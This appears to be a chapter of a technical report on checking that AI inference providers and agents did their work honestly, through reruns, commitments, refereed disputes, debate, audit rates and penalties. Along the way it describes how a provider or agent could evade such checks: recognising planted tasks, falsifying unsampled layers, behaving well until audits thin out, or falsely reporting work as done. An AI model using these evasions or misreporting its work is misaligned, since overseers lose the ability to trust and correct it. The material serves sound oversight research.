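The shared seed makes the test hard to cheat. A simpler test measures only how likely the provider's text is, on average, under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by running a compressed model at a slightly lower temperature, which made its text look as likely as the original model's. Token-DiFR still caught the compressed model, because the seed determines the expected token at each position and rounding could explain few others.

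In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They used temperature zero, which needs no seed. The scores for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with the precision each company advertised, while the other three companies' scores were higher. Two of these, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format with older built-in instructions, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that something differs from the reference, but the verifier has to find out what caused the difference. This kind of test is also better at finding mistakes than fraud, because a dishonest provider could run the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

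Token-DiFR needs a trusted copy of the model, so a customer can't use it on a model whose weights are secret, but the developer or an auditor with access to the weights could. For temperatures above zero, the provider must also let the verifier set the seed and disclose how it picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or replaces them.

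### Committing to intermediate values

Every layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers to the next. These intermediate values reveal compression much faster than the text does, because they change even when the chosen token stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression after two to four tokens using a compact summary of these values. The provider has to save the values during the run and commit to them.

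*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a network in which several computers each run some of a model's layers. Each computer commits to the values it passes on by combining them in a Merkle tree and signing the final hash. Verifiers then run the same layers over the finished text in one pass and compare the resulting values with the originals, allowing for rounding differences.

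A verifier could skip this work and approve the result, since most results are honestly produced. To prevent this, each verifier must commit to its own values before a random draw selects a few of those values. A program on a blockchain then checks the selected values against the original ones. The verifiers recompute everything, and only this check on them uses a sample.

Wang and colleagues tested the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 chip and an Nvidia graphics card. When both ran the same model, only 87 of 1,024 values were identical. When the Nvidia card ran a compressed version, 7 were identical. The exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size, was a better sign. Exponents differed for 3% of the values when both machines ran the same model and for 17% when the Nvidia card ran the compressed version. VeriLLM's stricter rule allows less than 5%.

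*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets a verifier check a model's output without rerunning the model. The provider turns the values from each layer into a polynomial and commits to it with a short code. After receiving the code, the verifier chooses some layers and asks for individual values. The provider returns each value with a proof that it belongs to the commitment. The verifier also checks the inputs to that value and recalculates the value from the model's weights, which doesn't require a GPU.

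Checking a sample of values can find only errors in that sample. Suppose the verifier picks a certain layer half the time and asks for 20 of its values. If the provider has falsified 10% of the values in that layer, the chance of catching it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 44%. If the provider has falsified only 0.1%, the chance is about 1%. Checking later layers doesn't reveal the change, because they correctly process the false values they receive. Compressing the whole model is much easier to catch, since it changes values in every layer.

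Baser and colleagues choose to check the layers where a change would probably affect the output most. A provider that knows this rule could falsify other layers, so they recommend sometimes choosing layers at random.

Correct intermediate values don't prove that the model chose the words. A provider could write "no overpayment found" itself, run the declared model over that sentence and commit to the resulting values, which would all be correct. Karvonen and colleagues raise this objection to all methods that check only internal values, and Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their commitment checks don't show where a text came from. The verifier also has to check that each token follows from the final values and the seed, as Token-DiFR does. VeriLLM includes this kind of check, at least for the last token.

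### What the checks cost

A cryptographic proof of the whole computation is much stronger evidence than a sample. The provider proves that it carried out every operation correctly, and the verifier can check this without repeating the work. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the provider can also keep the model's weights secret. The table compares zkLLM, a system that produces such proofs, with the methods that need less computation. The percentages are shares of the time the model took to generate the answer.

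| Method | Extra time for the provider | Time for the verifier | Model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun, Alves and colleagues | 1.8% | A full rerun; no time reported | Not named |
| Exact rerun of 50 out of 792 tokens, Chong and colleagues | None | 8% | Llama 3 8B |
| Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues | None | One pass over the text | Three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters |
| VeriLLM, Wang and colleagues | 3.6% for relaying and signing data | 2.6% | Qwen2.5-7B |
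| TensorCommitments, Baser and colleagues | 0.97% | 0.12% | Llama 2 13B |
| Full proof with zkLLM, as listed by Baser and colleagues | About 7,900% (803 seconds) | 39% (4 seconds) | Llama 2 13B |

A full zkLLM proof takes about 8,000 times as long to produce as the TensorCommitments evidence. But zkLLM caught all the attacks in the comparison by Baser and colleagues, while TensorCommitments caught 96%. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. If one proof can cover a single pass over the finished text, it would take far less time, but still much too long for everyday use.

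The developers measured their own methods, mostly on small open models, and some of their claims go beyond what they measured. Wang and colleagues claim that verification takes about 1% as much computing as generating the text. In their own timings, verification took 33 milliseconds and generation took 1,278, which is a ratio of 2.6%. Several verifiers worked in parallel, so the total computing may be larger. The formula behind the 1% claim divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer. For the 512-token prompt and 128-token answer in their test, this gives 80%.

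Alves and colleagues say they evaluated the cost of challenging a result, but they report only how repeatable and fast the model was. They also state that the company running the model never sees the customer's text, but they describe that company running the model on the text and encrypting it afterwards. A company that sends its contracts to such a service should ask who can read them.

The 96% detection rate for TensorCommitments comes from tests on attacks the researchers chose, such as adding noise to the model or changing names in the prompt. A provider that knows how the verifier selects its samples may evade detection more often than these attacks did.

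### Replaying an agent's run

All these methods assume that the verifier knows exactly what the model received. For a single question, this is the prompt. But an agent working on 1,000 invoices may call the model thousands of times, and most of those calls include earlier tool output.

If a refund arrives after the run, repeating the agent's ledger search gives a different result. The model then receives different text, and its answer may change even if the provider did nothing wrong. The verifier should therefore give the model the recorded tool responses at the same points in the run, rather than let the agent use its tools again. This also prevents the replay from paying a supplier twice.

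| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model and software, and the type of GPU | Rounding differs, or the verifier tests the wrong version |
| The whole prompt, including the provider's own instructions and its format | The reference model predicts different tokens |
| The seed, temperature and other sampling settings | The verifier can't predict the random choices |
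| Everything the model wrote, including reasoning that the user doesn't see | Later tokens depend on text that is missing |
| Every tool call and its exact response, including errors and timeouts | The next call to the model starts from different information |
| Web pages and files as the agent received them | They may have changed or disappeared |
| Any date or time that the agent read | A replay in May calculates different payment periods from the run in March |
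| The order in which responses arrived, and anything the software shortened or removed | The model sees the same facts in a different text |

A replay that uses a web page needs a saved copy of the page, because nobody can recover the page from its hash. The hash then shows whether anyone has changed the copy.

With a complete record, the verifier can check each call to the model separately. It doesn't have to replay the first 2,000 calls to check call 2,001, because the record contains everything the model received at that point. The provider can commit to the record after the run, and the verifier can then check a random sample of calls.

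A provider that also runs the tools can invent a ledger entry, put it in the record and run the declared model on it, and the replay will match perfectly. Responses signed by the bank or website that sent them are harder to fake. Alves and colleagues let a request include a commitment to documents and tool outputs, but leave signed records of outside calls to future work.

### True provenance, false report

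Verifying a run shows which model wrote a text, but not whether the text is true. If the declared model falsely writes that it checked all 1,000 contracts, every token will still match in a rerun, and a cryptographic proof of the whole computation will still pass. Chong and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

The record kept for the replay lists the files that the agent opened, so it can expose such a claim. If the agent opened them all but misread the discount clause, verifying the run shows only that the declared model made the mistake.

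## Settling a disagreement between two runs

When two runs of the same job give different results, a verifier can request a third run and count votes, but two bad runs will outvote a good one. Refereed delegation avoids the vote. A client with little computing power gives the same program to several providers, and the client gets the right result as long as one provider is honest. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) adapts the idea to ordinary Windows programs and tests it on live cloud servers.

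### Finding the step where two runs part

Suppose two providers run the same program for one million steps on the same data and report different results. The program's state after each step is everything in its memory at that moment. Both runs start in the same state and end in different ones, so there must be a step where they went from the same state to different ones. The same instruction applied to the same state has only one correct outcome, so at least one provider got that step wrong.

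The referee uses binary search to find the first step where the two runs differ. It asks both providers for a hash of their state halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first half. The referee repeats this on the half containing the difference until one step remains. In the table's example, step 612,345 is the first with different outcomes.

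| Round | Compared after step | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Same | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Different | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Different | 500,001 to 625,000 |
| 4 | 562,500 | Same | 562,501 to 625,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 612,343 | Same | 612,344 and 612,345 |
| 20 | 612,344 | Same | 612,345 |

Each round halves the range of steps in dispute, so twenty rounds are enough for a million steps (2^20 is 1,048,576), and thirty are enough for a billion. The referee then carries out step 612,345 itself and checks which hash is right.

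The referee can check the disputed step without a copy of the program's memory. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes how the providers hash their memory in a Merkle tree. One of them sends only the few values that the disputed step reads or writes, along with the neighbouring hashes that tie each value to the state both sides agreed on.

A dishonest provider can send any hash during the search, but this doesn't help it. If it sends the honest hash for the midpoint, it has accepted the first half and must defend a false result in the second. Otherwise, it must defend a false result in the first half. Either way, it must eventually defend a single false step that the referee can check. The two runs may also match again after their first difference and then diverge a second time. The search might then find the later divergence, which also exposes the false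 run.

With more than two providers, the referee can settle disputes between two providers at a time. This becomes slow if anyone may take part, because one cheat can register under a thousand names and force the honest provider to refute a thousand false results. Nehab and Teixeira designed a tournament in which the honest provider's work on disputes grows only with the logarithm of the number of opponents, so a thousand opponents take roughly three times as much work as ten.

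*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version of the original work, adds a method that needs only one round but covers a narrower class of computations.

### Verde: the same search in a neural network

*opML* (2024) applies the halving search to machine-learning programs, with a program on a blockchain as the referee. But a neural network's state can take up many gigabytes. Hashing everything a model with eight billion parameters carries from one training step to the next takes about 15 seconds, too long to repeat after every step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the providers save and hash only occasional checkpoints, and searches in two phases.

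1. **Find the training step.** Each provider sends the hashes of, say, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs. Both providers rerun only the stretch before it, this time with 20 checkpoints inside that stretch, and repeat this until a single training step remains.
2. **Find the operator.** A training step is a fixed sequence of operators, such as matrix multiplications. Each provider sends one hash per operator, which covers its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first that differs.
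3. **Settle the difference.** If the providers used different operators, the referee looks at the client's description of the model. If they used different inputs, it checks which input matches the starting checkpoint or the earlier results that both accepted. If only the outputs differ, it recomputes that one operator.

The checkpoint hashes are built from the operator hashes, so a provider can't change its account between the first phase and the second. Recomputing one operator takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

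With 20 checkpoints per level, a training run of 8,000 steps has its first checkpoints 400 steps apart, the next 20 apart, and the last one step apart. Each provider reruns 400 steps, then 20, then one, for a total of 421 steps, or 5.3% of the original work. Arun and colleagues put the figure for this number of checkpoints at under 6%. With 100 checkpoints per level it falls below 1.1%, but the storage needed for a model with eight billion parameters rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

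The search works only if honest providers get identical numbers, but different GPUs round differently. Verde therefore comes with RepOps, a library that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. This slows the computation by an amount that depends on the hardware. The table shows the extra time compared with the usual software.

| Model and GPU | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|
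| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Arun and colleagues' figure of about 60% overhead for the smaller Llama model therefore applies only to the hardware in the first row. On that hardware, two providers together use about 3.3 times as much computing as a single ordinary run. On the T4, training with two providers takes more than nine times as much. RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per provider. Large models usually run at lower precision on many GPUs, so a commercial service would have to give up speed or extend the library to use RepOps.

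### What one honest provider guarantees

If one provider is honest, the referee always accepts its result, however many others contradict it. But the referee checks only what the providers disagree on, so somebody has to raise a dispute. If they all return the same wrong result, the referee accepts it.

If no provider is honest but their results differ, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts the last one's wrong result. Suppose provider A makes its first mistake at step 200,000 and provider B at step 700,000. The search finds step 200,000, where A is wrong, so B wins. A dispute proves only that the loser's result came from a false step, so the winner's result may also be wrong.

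The guarantee therefore depends on choosing providers that are unlikely to fail together. Arun and colleagues warn about providers that rent from the same data centre. They also note that somebody has to pay providers to take part in disputes, or honest ones may not bother.

"Honest" here means only that the provider ran the program as specified, so a misreading by the declared model causes no dispute.

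### What carries over to agents

Two sound agents can pass through different states. One may open the contracts in alphabetical order and the other by date. Their outputs differ within the first few words, so the verifier learns nothing from finding the first difference. A difference proves a fault only if both runs had to do exactly the same thing, which requires the same model, settings and seed, identical arithmetic, and recorded tool responses in place of live ones.

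Under those conditions, a company could have two providers replay an agent's run and settle any dispute between them itself. It would search for the first model call where the replays differ, then the first token within that call, then the first operator. A run with 5,000 calls of 2,000 tokens each has ten million tokens, so halving the search range each round would find the token in about 24 rounds.

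Randomness also makes disagreements harder to settle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that if each step involves some randomness, a dishonest run can choose its "random" outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the result is extremely unlikely. Suppose the contracts contain 20 clauses that a fair reader could take either way, and an agent settles all 20 in the supplier's favour. A referee who checks any one of these readings will find it reasonable, but tossing a coin for each clause would produce all 20 less than once in a million attempts.

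*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) solves this by having both sides produce the randomness. Each side picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either side picked its number at random, the result is random and the other side can't steer it.

If two agents have already done the task in their own way, the verifier can still compare the intermediate results that any sound method must produce. For invoice 412, these are the delivery date, the clause, the day the 30 days begin, the amount due and the amount paid. If both runs give the same delivery date and clause but different starting days, the accountant only has to decide when the 30 days begin.

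### Comparing reasoning where it branches

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a program that automates this kind of comparison for written reasoning. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and arranges them in a tree. Steps with similar wording share a branch, and a step that matches no existing one starts a new branch. Wherever the tree splits, a language model called the auditor reads the reasoning that the agents share up to that point and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the better-supported branch and continues down the tree. If more than one branch looks plausible, the program can keep several and decide between them later.

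An auditor that sees how many agents support each branch may just pick the one with the most support. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their auditor on cases that had both right and wrong branches, which couldn't be told apart by their number of supporters.

AgentAuditor was tested on answers from groups of small Llama and Qwen models, using four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions on mathematics and general knowledge. It was on average 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote, with gains ranging from 1.0 to 5.7 points. A language model that read all the reasoning was slightly less accurate than the vote in three of the four arrangements, and it used 81% more tokens than AgentAuditor. Narrowing the question seems to have made the auditor more accurate as well as reducing how much it had to read.

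The auditor improves on a majority vote when most agents are wrong but a minority is right. On school mathematics problems of this kind, it picked the right answer 65% of the time, while a majority vote never does. But it also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities, which are much more common. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the majority is right 850 times, and a minority is right on 50 of the rest. At these rates, the auditor would correct 33 wrong answers and make 23 correct ones wrong, a net gain of one percentage point. With the strongest model tested, whose agents already got more than 92% of the school mathematics problems right by voting, the gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

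The auditor can't find an answer that no agent gave, and if all the agents reason the same way, the tree has no branches to compare. Grouping steps by similarity is risky for a task like the invoices. "The 30 days begin on the invoice date" and "the 30 days begin on the delivery date" are nearly the same sentence, so a program might put them on one branch and hide the only difference that matters. The auditor also judges the text of the reasoning without opening the contract. For a real dispute, it would be safer to use the tree to find the disputed sentence and then have somebody check it against the contract.

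### Debate: narrowing a claim instead of a computation

In the debate proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI agents argue for their answers in short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge follows one line of argument until it reaches a point simple enough to judge.

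Their example is counting prime numbers, and a small version shows how the dispute narrows. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26 because she thinks 91 is prime. The judge asks how many are in each half, and she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 above. Bob knows that there are only 10 above 50, so he disputes the second half. Alice must now divide her 11 between the numbers up to 75 and those above, and again one of her two figures must be false. After Bob has chosen six times, only the number 91 is left. Until then the judge has only had to add. Now the judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and sees that 91 is not prime.

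Irving and colleagues show that if the debaters play perfectly and the judge can reliably carry out short calculations, debate can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. The proof doesn't cover real debaters, for whom the method relies on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question.

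A later method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is simpler and suits the invoices better. One agent submits all its working, the other points to where it sees a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. This resembles a challenge, except that a rival chooses the item to check. If the first agent invented only one of its 1,000 entries, 30 random draws would include it 3% of the time. A competent rival that has done the same work and is trying to win would point to that entry. The judge should make the rival name the *first* mistake, as Irving and colleagues suggest for long proofs, so that it can't move on to another objection whenever one fails.

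The same method allows for judgement calls. In one example, an agent reviewing studies on caffeine and learning leaves one out because the study was flawed in its design. The agent must state how likely people are to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If the rival agent objects, the question goes to human raters, and the first agent wins if roughly three quarters of them see the flaw. An agent can therefore lose by overstating its confidence as well as by being wrong.

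Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the work, provided that small shifts in individual judgements change the outcome only slightly. But with a typical setting, their formula gives about 20 million judgements to settle one objection. They chose the constants to make the proof work, so a practical version would have to use far fewer judgements and accept a weaker guarantee.

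Irving and colleagues had two programs, one honest and one lying, debate which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, a third program, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. When the liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies. When the liar could change its answer, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. When the six pixels were instead chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time.

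The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. When agents argue about a contract, the judge needs to see the contract itself, because the agents could misquote it. People also tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, which Irving and colleagues list as one reason debate might fail.

Experiments on language models often use "debate" to mean that agents read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, small models that did this got 56.3% of the questions right, compared with 53.2% for a vote among separate answers from one model. The result suggests that discussion can help a little, but it doesn't show whether a judge can tell which of two opposed agents is lying.

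### Arguments too tangled to refute

The most serious theoretical objection to debate is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument that an honest debater could refute only with an impossible amount of work. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong.

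Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits her claim into two parts, that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. Bob can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. He has to guess which half contains one, and if he disputes the wrong half, he loses because Alice's statement about it is true. The judge could run the same quick test here, but most questions have no such shortcut.

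This can't happen in refereed delegation, because the honest provider has run every step and can always say where the other run departs from its own. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem similarly, by covering only work that a person could in principle have checked in full. The invoice list meets this condition, since each entry rests on a few pages. A claim such as "this supplier was the best choice" may not, because it can depend on hundreds of soft judgements that neither agent has worked through.

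In 2025, the same three researchers proposed a new form, prover–estimator debate, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Any design that solves the problem has to let the honest side win without first finding the false step, which the halving search can't do.

### Using two rivals to compare models

A referee can also use two opposed parties to decide which of two models is more accurate. In *Refereed Learning*, a verifier wants to compare models whose predictions are expensive to check. For example, checking a prediction of how proteins interact may require a laboratory experiment. Without help, measuring the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 checks.

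If at least one of two provers is honest, the verifier may need to check only one case itself. It draws a random sample of cases and asks both provers for the true result of each. If they agree on every case, the verifier uses their figures, which must be right because one prover is honest. If they disagree, it checks one disputed case itself and accepts *all* the figures from the prover that was right on that case.

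A random sample of moderate size may contain no case on which two almost perfect models differ, so it can't reliably show which is better. *Refereed Learning* gives a method by which the provers help the verifier sample only from the cases where the models disagree, and a dishonest prover can't distort the sample. In the simplest setting, the verifier almost certainly chooses a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher than that of the better one. If the better model is wrong on 1% of cases, the verifier can limit the chosen model's error rate to 1.1%. For other ways of weighting cases and errors, the limit in this example is a little over 3%. The verifier does little work, but the provers may have to examine a number of cases that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

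A company could use the simpler method to choose between two agents for its invoices, with two outside auditors as the provers and its own accountant making the single check. But the method assumes that an honest prover is never wrong. If the honest auditor misreads one invoice out of 300, the accountant might check that invoice, and the company would then accept every figure from the dishonest auditor. Checking ten of the disputed invoices would take the accountant longer, but a single mistake would no longer decide the result.

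## Deciding how often to check

Every check takes somebody's time, so the verifier has to choose an audit rate, the share of results to check. The right rate depends mostly on whether the verifier wants to learn how an agent usually behaves or to stop a particular false result.

### Repeated cheating and a single false result

Suppose 1% of an agent's results are false, and a check always recognises a false one. Then 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false result, by the same arithmetic as for joint failures. That chance hardly changes whether there are 10,000 results (an audit rate of 3%) or ten million (0.003%).

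Suppose only one of 10,000 results is false, but it gives the wrong account for a €200,000 payment. A verifier who checks 5% of the results at random has a 5% chance of catching it. To have a 95% chance, the verifier has to check 95% of the results.

If one mistake can be expensive, it's better to compare the cost of a check with the expected loss. If 10% of verdicts are wrong and a check costs €5, checking is worthwhile when a wrong verdict would cost more than €50. This check has to happen before the payment, but a check on the agent's general behaviour can happen afterwards.

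A low audit rate also lets an agent that cheats repeatedly go undetected for a while. If the verifier checks 5% of results, an average of 19 false results get through before it checks a false one.

### When the test is weak

Many tests miss most of the cheating they look for. If an agent cheats on a share α of its results and the test recognises a share d of those, each audit exposes the agent with probability αd. To limit the chance of missing it altogether to η, the verifier needs

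N = log η / log(1 − αd)

audits. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, give the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that detects 1% of those cases. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of success, and 95% confidence takes about 3,000 audits. With a perfect test, 29 would be enough.

One system looks for providers that secretly run a cheaper model. The provider commits to its logits along with each answer. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and reveals itself only after the answer has arrived. The provider must then prove how far its logits were from those of the declared model at full precision. In tests, the audit detected a switch to a smaller model in 42 to 99% of requests, but compression to 8 bits in only 1.3 to 10.3%.

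Each audit took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request. Three thousand audits therefore take at least as long as answering 1.2 million requests, which is negligible for a provider that answers billions a day but not for one that answers a million a day.

With so many audits, even rare false alarms matter. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one honest request in 100,000 fails the test. To protect honest providers, they tolerate up to three failures among 3,000 audits a day. This lowers the chance of catching the provider in the example to about 35% a day, although that provider would still almost certainly be caught within a month. Tolerating only one failure would raise the daily chance to 80%, and an honest provider would be wrongly flagged about once in six years. But the false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because no honest request failed in their tests, so some extra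 margin is reasonable.

The method assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating less often would save it little. This assumption is plausible for a firm trying to cut its computing bill, but it doesn't cover an agent that makes up one important figure.

### Planting tasks with known answers

The verifier can mix in tasks whose answers it already knows instead of checking real results. The company could take 20 old invoices with known overpayments, change the names and dates, and add them to the batch. If an agent reports "no overpayment" for a fifth of the invoices without looking, it will miss at least one of the 20 about 99% of the time. A program can compare the agent's answers with the key, so the accountant doesn't have to read anything. The planted invoices also show how many overpayments an honest agent misses. Adding a few invoices without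 overpayments would show how often it raises false alarms.

The planted invoices must look like the real ones. If the agent recognises half of the 20 and processes those correctly, its chance of escaping detection rises from 1% to 11%. If it recognises all of them, it gets a perfect score however it handles the real ones, and the company trusts it more than before. Even an agent that isn't trying to cheat may read a planted invoice more closely if the invoice number is out of sequence or the supplier appears nowhere else in the ledger.

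Good planted tasks therefore take work to make, and the company can't reuse them safely if agents keep notes between runs. It also has to remove them before anyone writes to the suppliers.

*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) describes a solution for large searches. Suppose a participant has to go through a range of numbers and report any that produce a certain output. The supervisor secretly picks a few numbers in that range, calculates their outputs and adds these to the list of outputs to look for. The participant can't tell the planted outputs from the real targets, and if it skips part of the range, it will probably miss some of the planted ones. The supervisor can also add outputs that no number in the range produces, so that the participant never knows when it has found everything and can stop.

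In VeriLLM, the network in which several computers share the work of running a model, workers both answer customers and check other workers' answers. Wang and colleagues use the same message format for both jobs, so that a worker can't tell the two apart and be honest only when checking. They claim this only for the phase in which the model reads text. A worker that then has to generate new text presumably knows that it is serving a customer.

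If convincing planted tasks are too hard to make, the verifier can instead check a sample of the real entries after the agent has committed to them.

### Experience from volunteer computing

Scientists have dealt with unreliable helpers for decades. BOINC is a platform that lets people lend their home computers to research projects. It had about 700,000 active devices when Anderson (2019) described it in *BOINC*. The owners are anonymous, and some have returned wrong results by accident or on purpose.

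In its basic form, BOINC sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they don't, it sends the job to a third, and keeps adding computers until enough results match or it reaches a limit. This at least doubles the work. BOINC therefore offers adaptive replication, which counts how many results in a row from each computer have passed the comparison. Once the count exceeds a threshold, BOINC repeats only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count grows. Most computers are reliable, so the total work falls to little more than one run per job.

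BOINC keeps a separate count for each version of a program, because a computer may be reliable with its main processor but not with its graphics chip. A company could likewise keep a record for each combination of model version, tools and type of task, and reset it when the provider updates the model.

In BOINC, the chance of a repeat falls towards zero as a computer's record of good results grows. The company shouldn't copy this, because a long good record is little evidence against bad behaviour set off by a trigger that hasn't come up yet, and a dishonest provider could behave well until the checks have almost stopped. It would be safer to keep the audit rate at a few percent or more.

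Some jobs, such as testing whether large numbers are prime, nearly always have the same answer. A volunteer can skip the work, return that answer every time, and usually match the other computer. Anderson recommends making the program also return intermediate values from the calculation. The invoice entries include delivery note numbers for the same reason, since the usual answer there is "no overpayment".

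Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compares voting with spot-checking, in which the supervisor checks each result with a small probability q. If a worker fails one check, the supervisor bans it, discards all its earlier results and has other workers redo them, so one failed check removes many errors.

If each worker does 100 jobs and the supervisor checks 10% of them, a saboteur in this model does the most harm by falsifying only about ten results. On average, the supervisor checks one of those ten, and the saboteur escapes detection about 37% of the time. If 20% of the workers are saboteurs, at most about 0.9% of the accepted results are false, by Sarmenta's formula. The checks add only about 11% to the running time.

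The result depends on the ban. If saboteurs can leave after ten jobs and return under a new name, the limit rises to 20%, which is no better than having no checks. A company that rents agents faces the same problem if a provider can close one account and open another.

Spot-checking takes little extra work, but voting is better at reducing errors to very low levels. Sarmenta combines the two by estimating the probability that each result is right, based on how many workers agree on it and how many checks those workers have passed. The supervisor has the job repeated until this probability is high enough. In simulations where 20% of workers were saboteurs, reducing the error rate to one in a million took about three times the original work. Majority voting alone would take an estimated 32 times or more. Each simulated saboteur falsified results at random, so the simulations don't cover copies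 of one model that all react to the same trigger.

### When a penalty deters

A check can also prevent cheating, if whoever cheats has something to lose. Suppose a provider gains g from a false result that nobody checks and pays a penalty L if a check exposes it. With an audit rate a, it gains g with probability 1 − a and loses L with probability a. On average, cheating doesn't pay if

aL > (1 − a)g.

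If the verifier audits 5% of results, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain, because it has to outweigh the gains from the false results that get past the verifier. At 1%, it must be more than 99 times the gain. If the verifier audits 5% of results but recognises only half of the false ones it checks, the effective rate is 2.5%, and the penalty must be more than 39 times the gain.

Alves and colleagues use the same condition for EigenAI, where the provider running the model puts down a deposit and loses it if a rerun gives a different result. A figure in their paper gives a slightly different threshold, a > g/L, which would be right if the provider kept its gain even after a check exposed it. This may be more realistic, because a provider that ran a smaller model has saved on computing whether or not it is caught. If 5% of runs are checked, the penalty would then have to exceed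 20 times the gain.

Larger fines make it possible to check less often, which is especially useful when a check takes as much work as the task itself. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2013) considers this case for a "boss" who hires untrusted contractors. But a fine can't exceed what the provider can pay. With a €2,000 deposit and 1% of results checked, cheating pays if it gains more than about €20 per result. Large fines also make false alarms expensive for honest providers, who will either charge more or stay away.

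All of this applies to a firm, which can lose a deposit or a customer and can respond by choosing a better model, testing it more thoroughly or no longer cutting corners. The model itself has no deposit to lose. Telling an agent in its prompt that the company checks 5% of its entries might make its reports more accurate, but only an experiment with that agent, not the formula, could show whether it does.

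Penalties also can't deter unintended mistakes, such as misreading a discount clause. But they can give the provider a reason to look for such mistakes if the contract makes the provider liable for false reports as well as for running the wrong model.

### Why checkers stop checking

The formula assumes that somebody carries out the checks. Suppose the company hires outside checkers and pays them €500 for each false result they find. If each check costs them €5, they profit only if more than 1% of the results are false. If penalties reduce that share to 0.1%, a checker spends €5,000 on average to earn €500. Reporting every result as correct without checking costs nothing and is right 99.9% of the time. If the checkers do this, cheating becomes profitable again.

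*It Takes Two* (2024) states the verifier's dilemma as a theorem: as the share of cheats approaches zero, the reward needed to cover the cost of checking grows past any fixed limit. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) shows a related result: when checkers report only success or failure, no scheme of rewards can make constant honesty the best choice for both the checkers and those they check.

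Paying checkers a fixed fee for each check doesn't motivate them to check, because they can collect the fee without looking. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) make this point in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* and propose a different remedy. Truebit, their system for outsourcing computations, occasionally forces a provider to submit a wrong result and pays it for doing so. A checker who reports the error wins a large jackpot, so checkers have a reason to look even if no provider ever cheats.

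The 2019 version of *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* sets the rate of forced errors at one in 1,000 tasks on average. If a check costs €5, the jackpot must be at least €5,000 to cover 1,000 checks. A lower rate might discourage checkers because they would wait too long for a reward.

Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of these jackpots the "Achilles' heel" of their system. People will look for ways to spot the forced errors without doing the checks, so the errors must look random and the providers must have no reason to reveal them. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) raises two more objections to deliberate errors. If only some providers make them, checkers may watch only those providers, and somebody has to cover the deposits at stake when a checker finds one. The paper suggests hiding rewards that a checker can find only by searching properly,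 so that checking pays even when the work has no errors.

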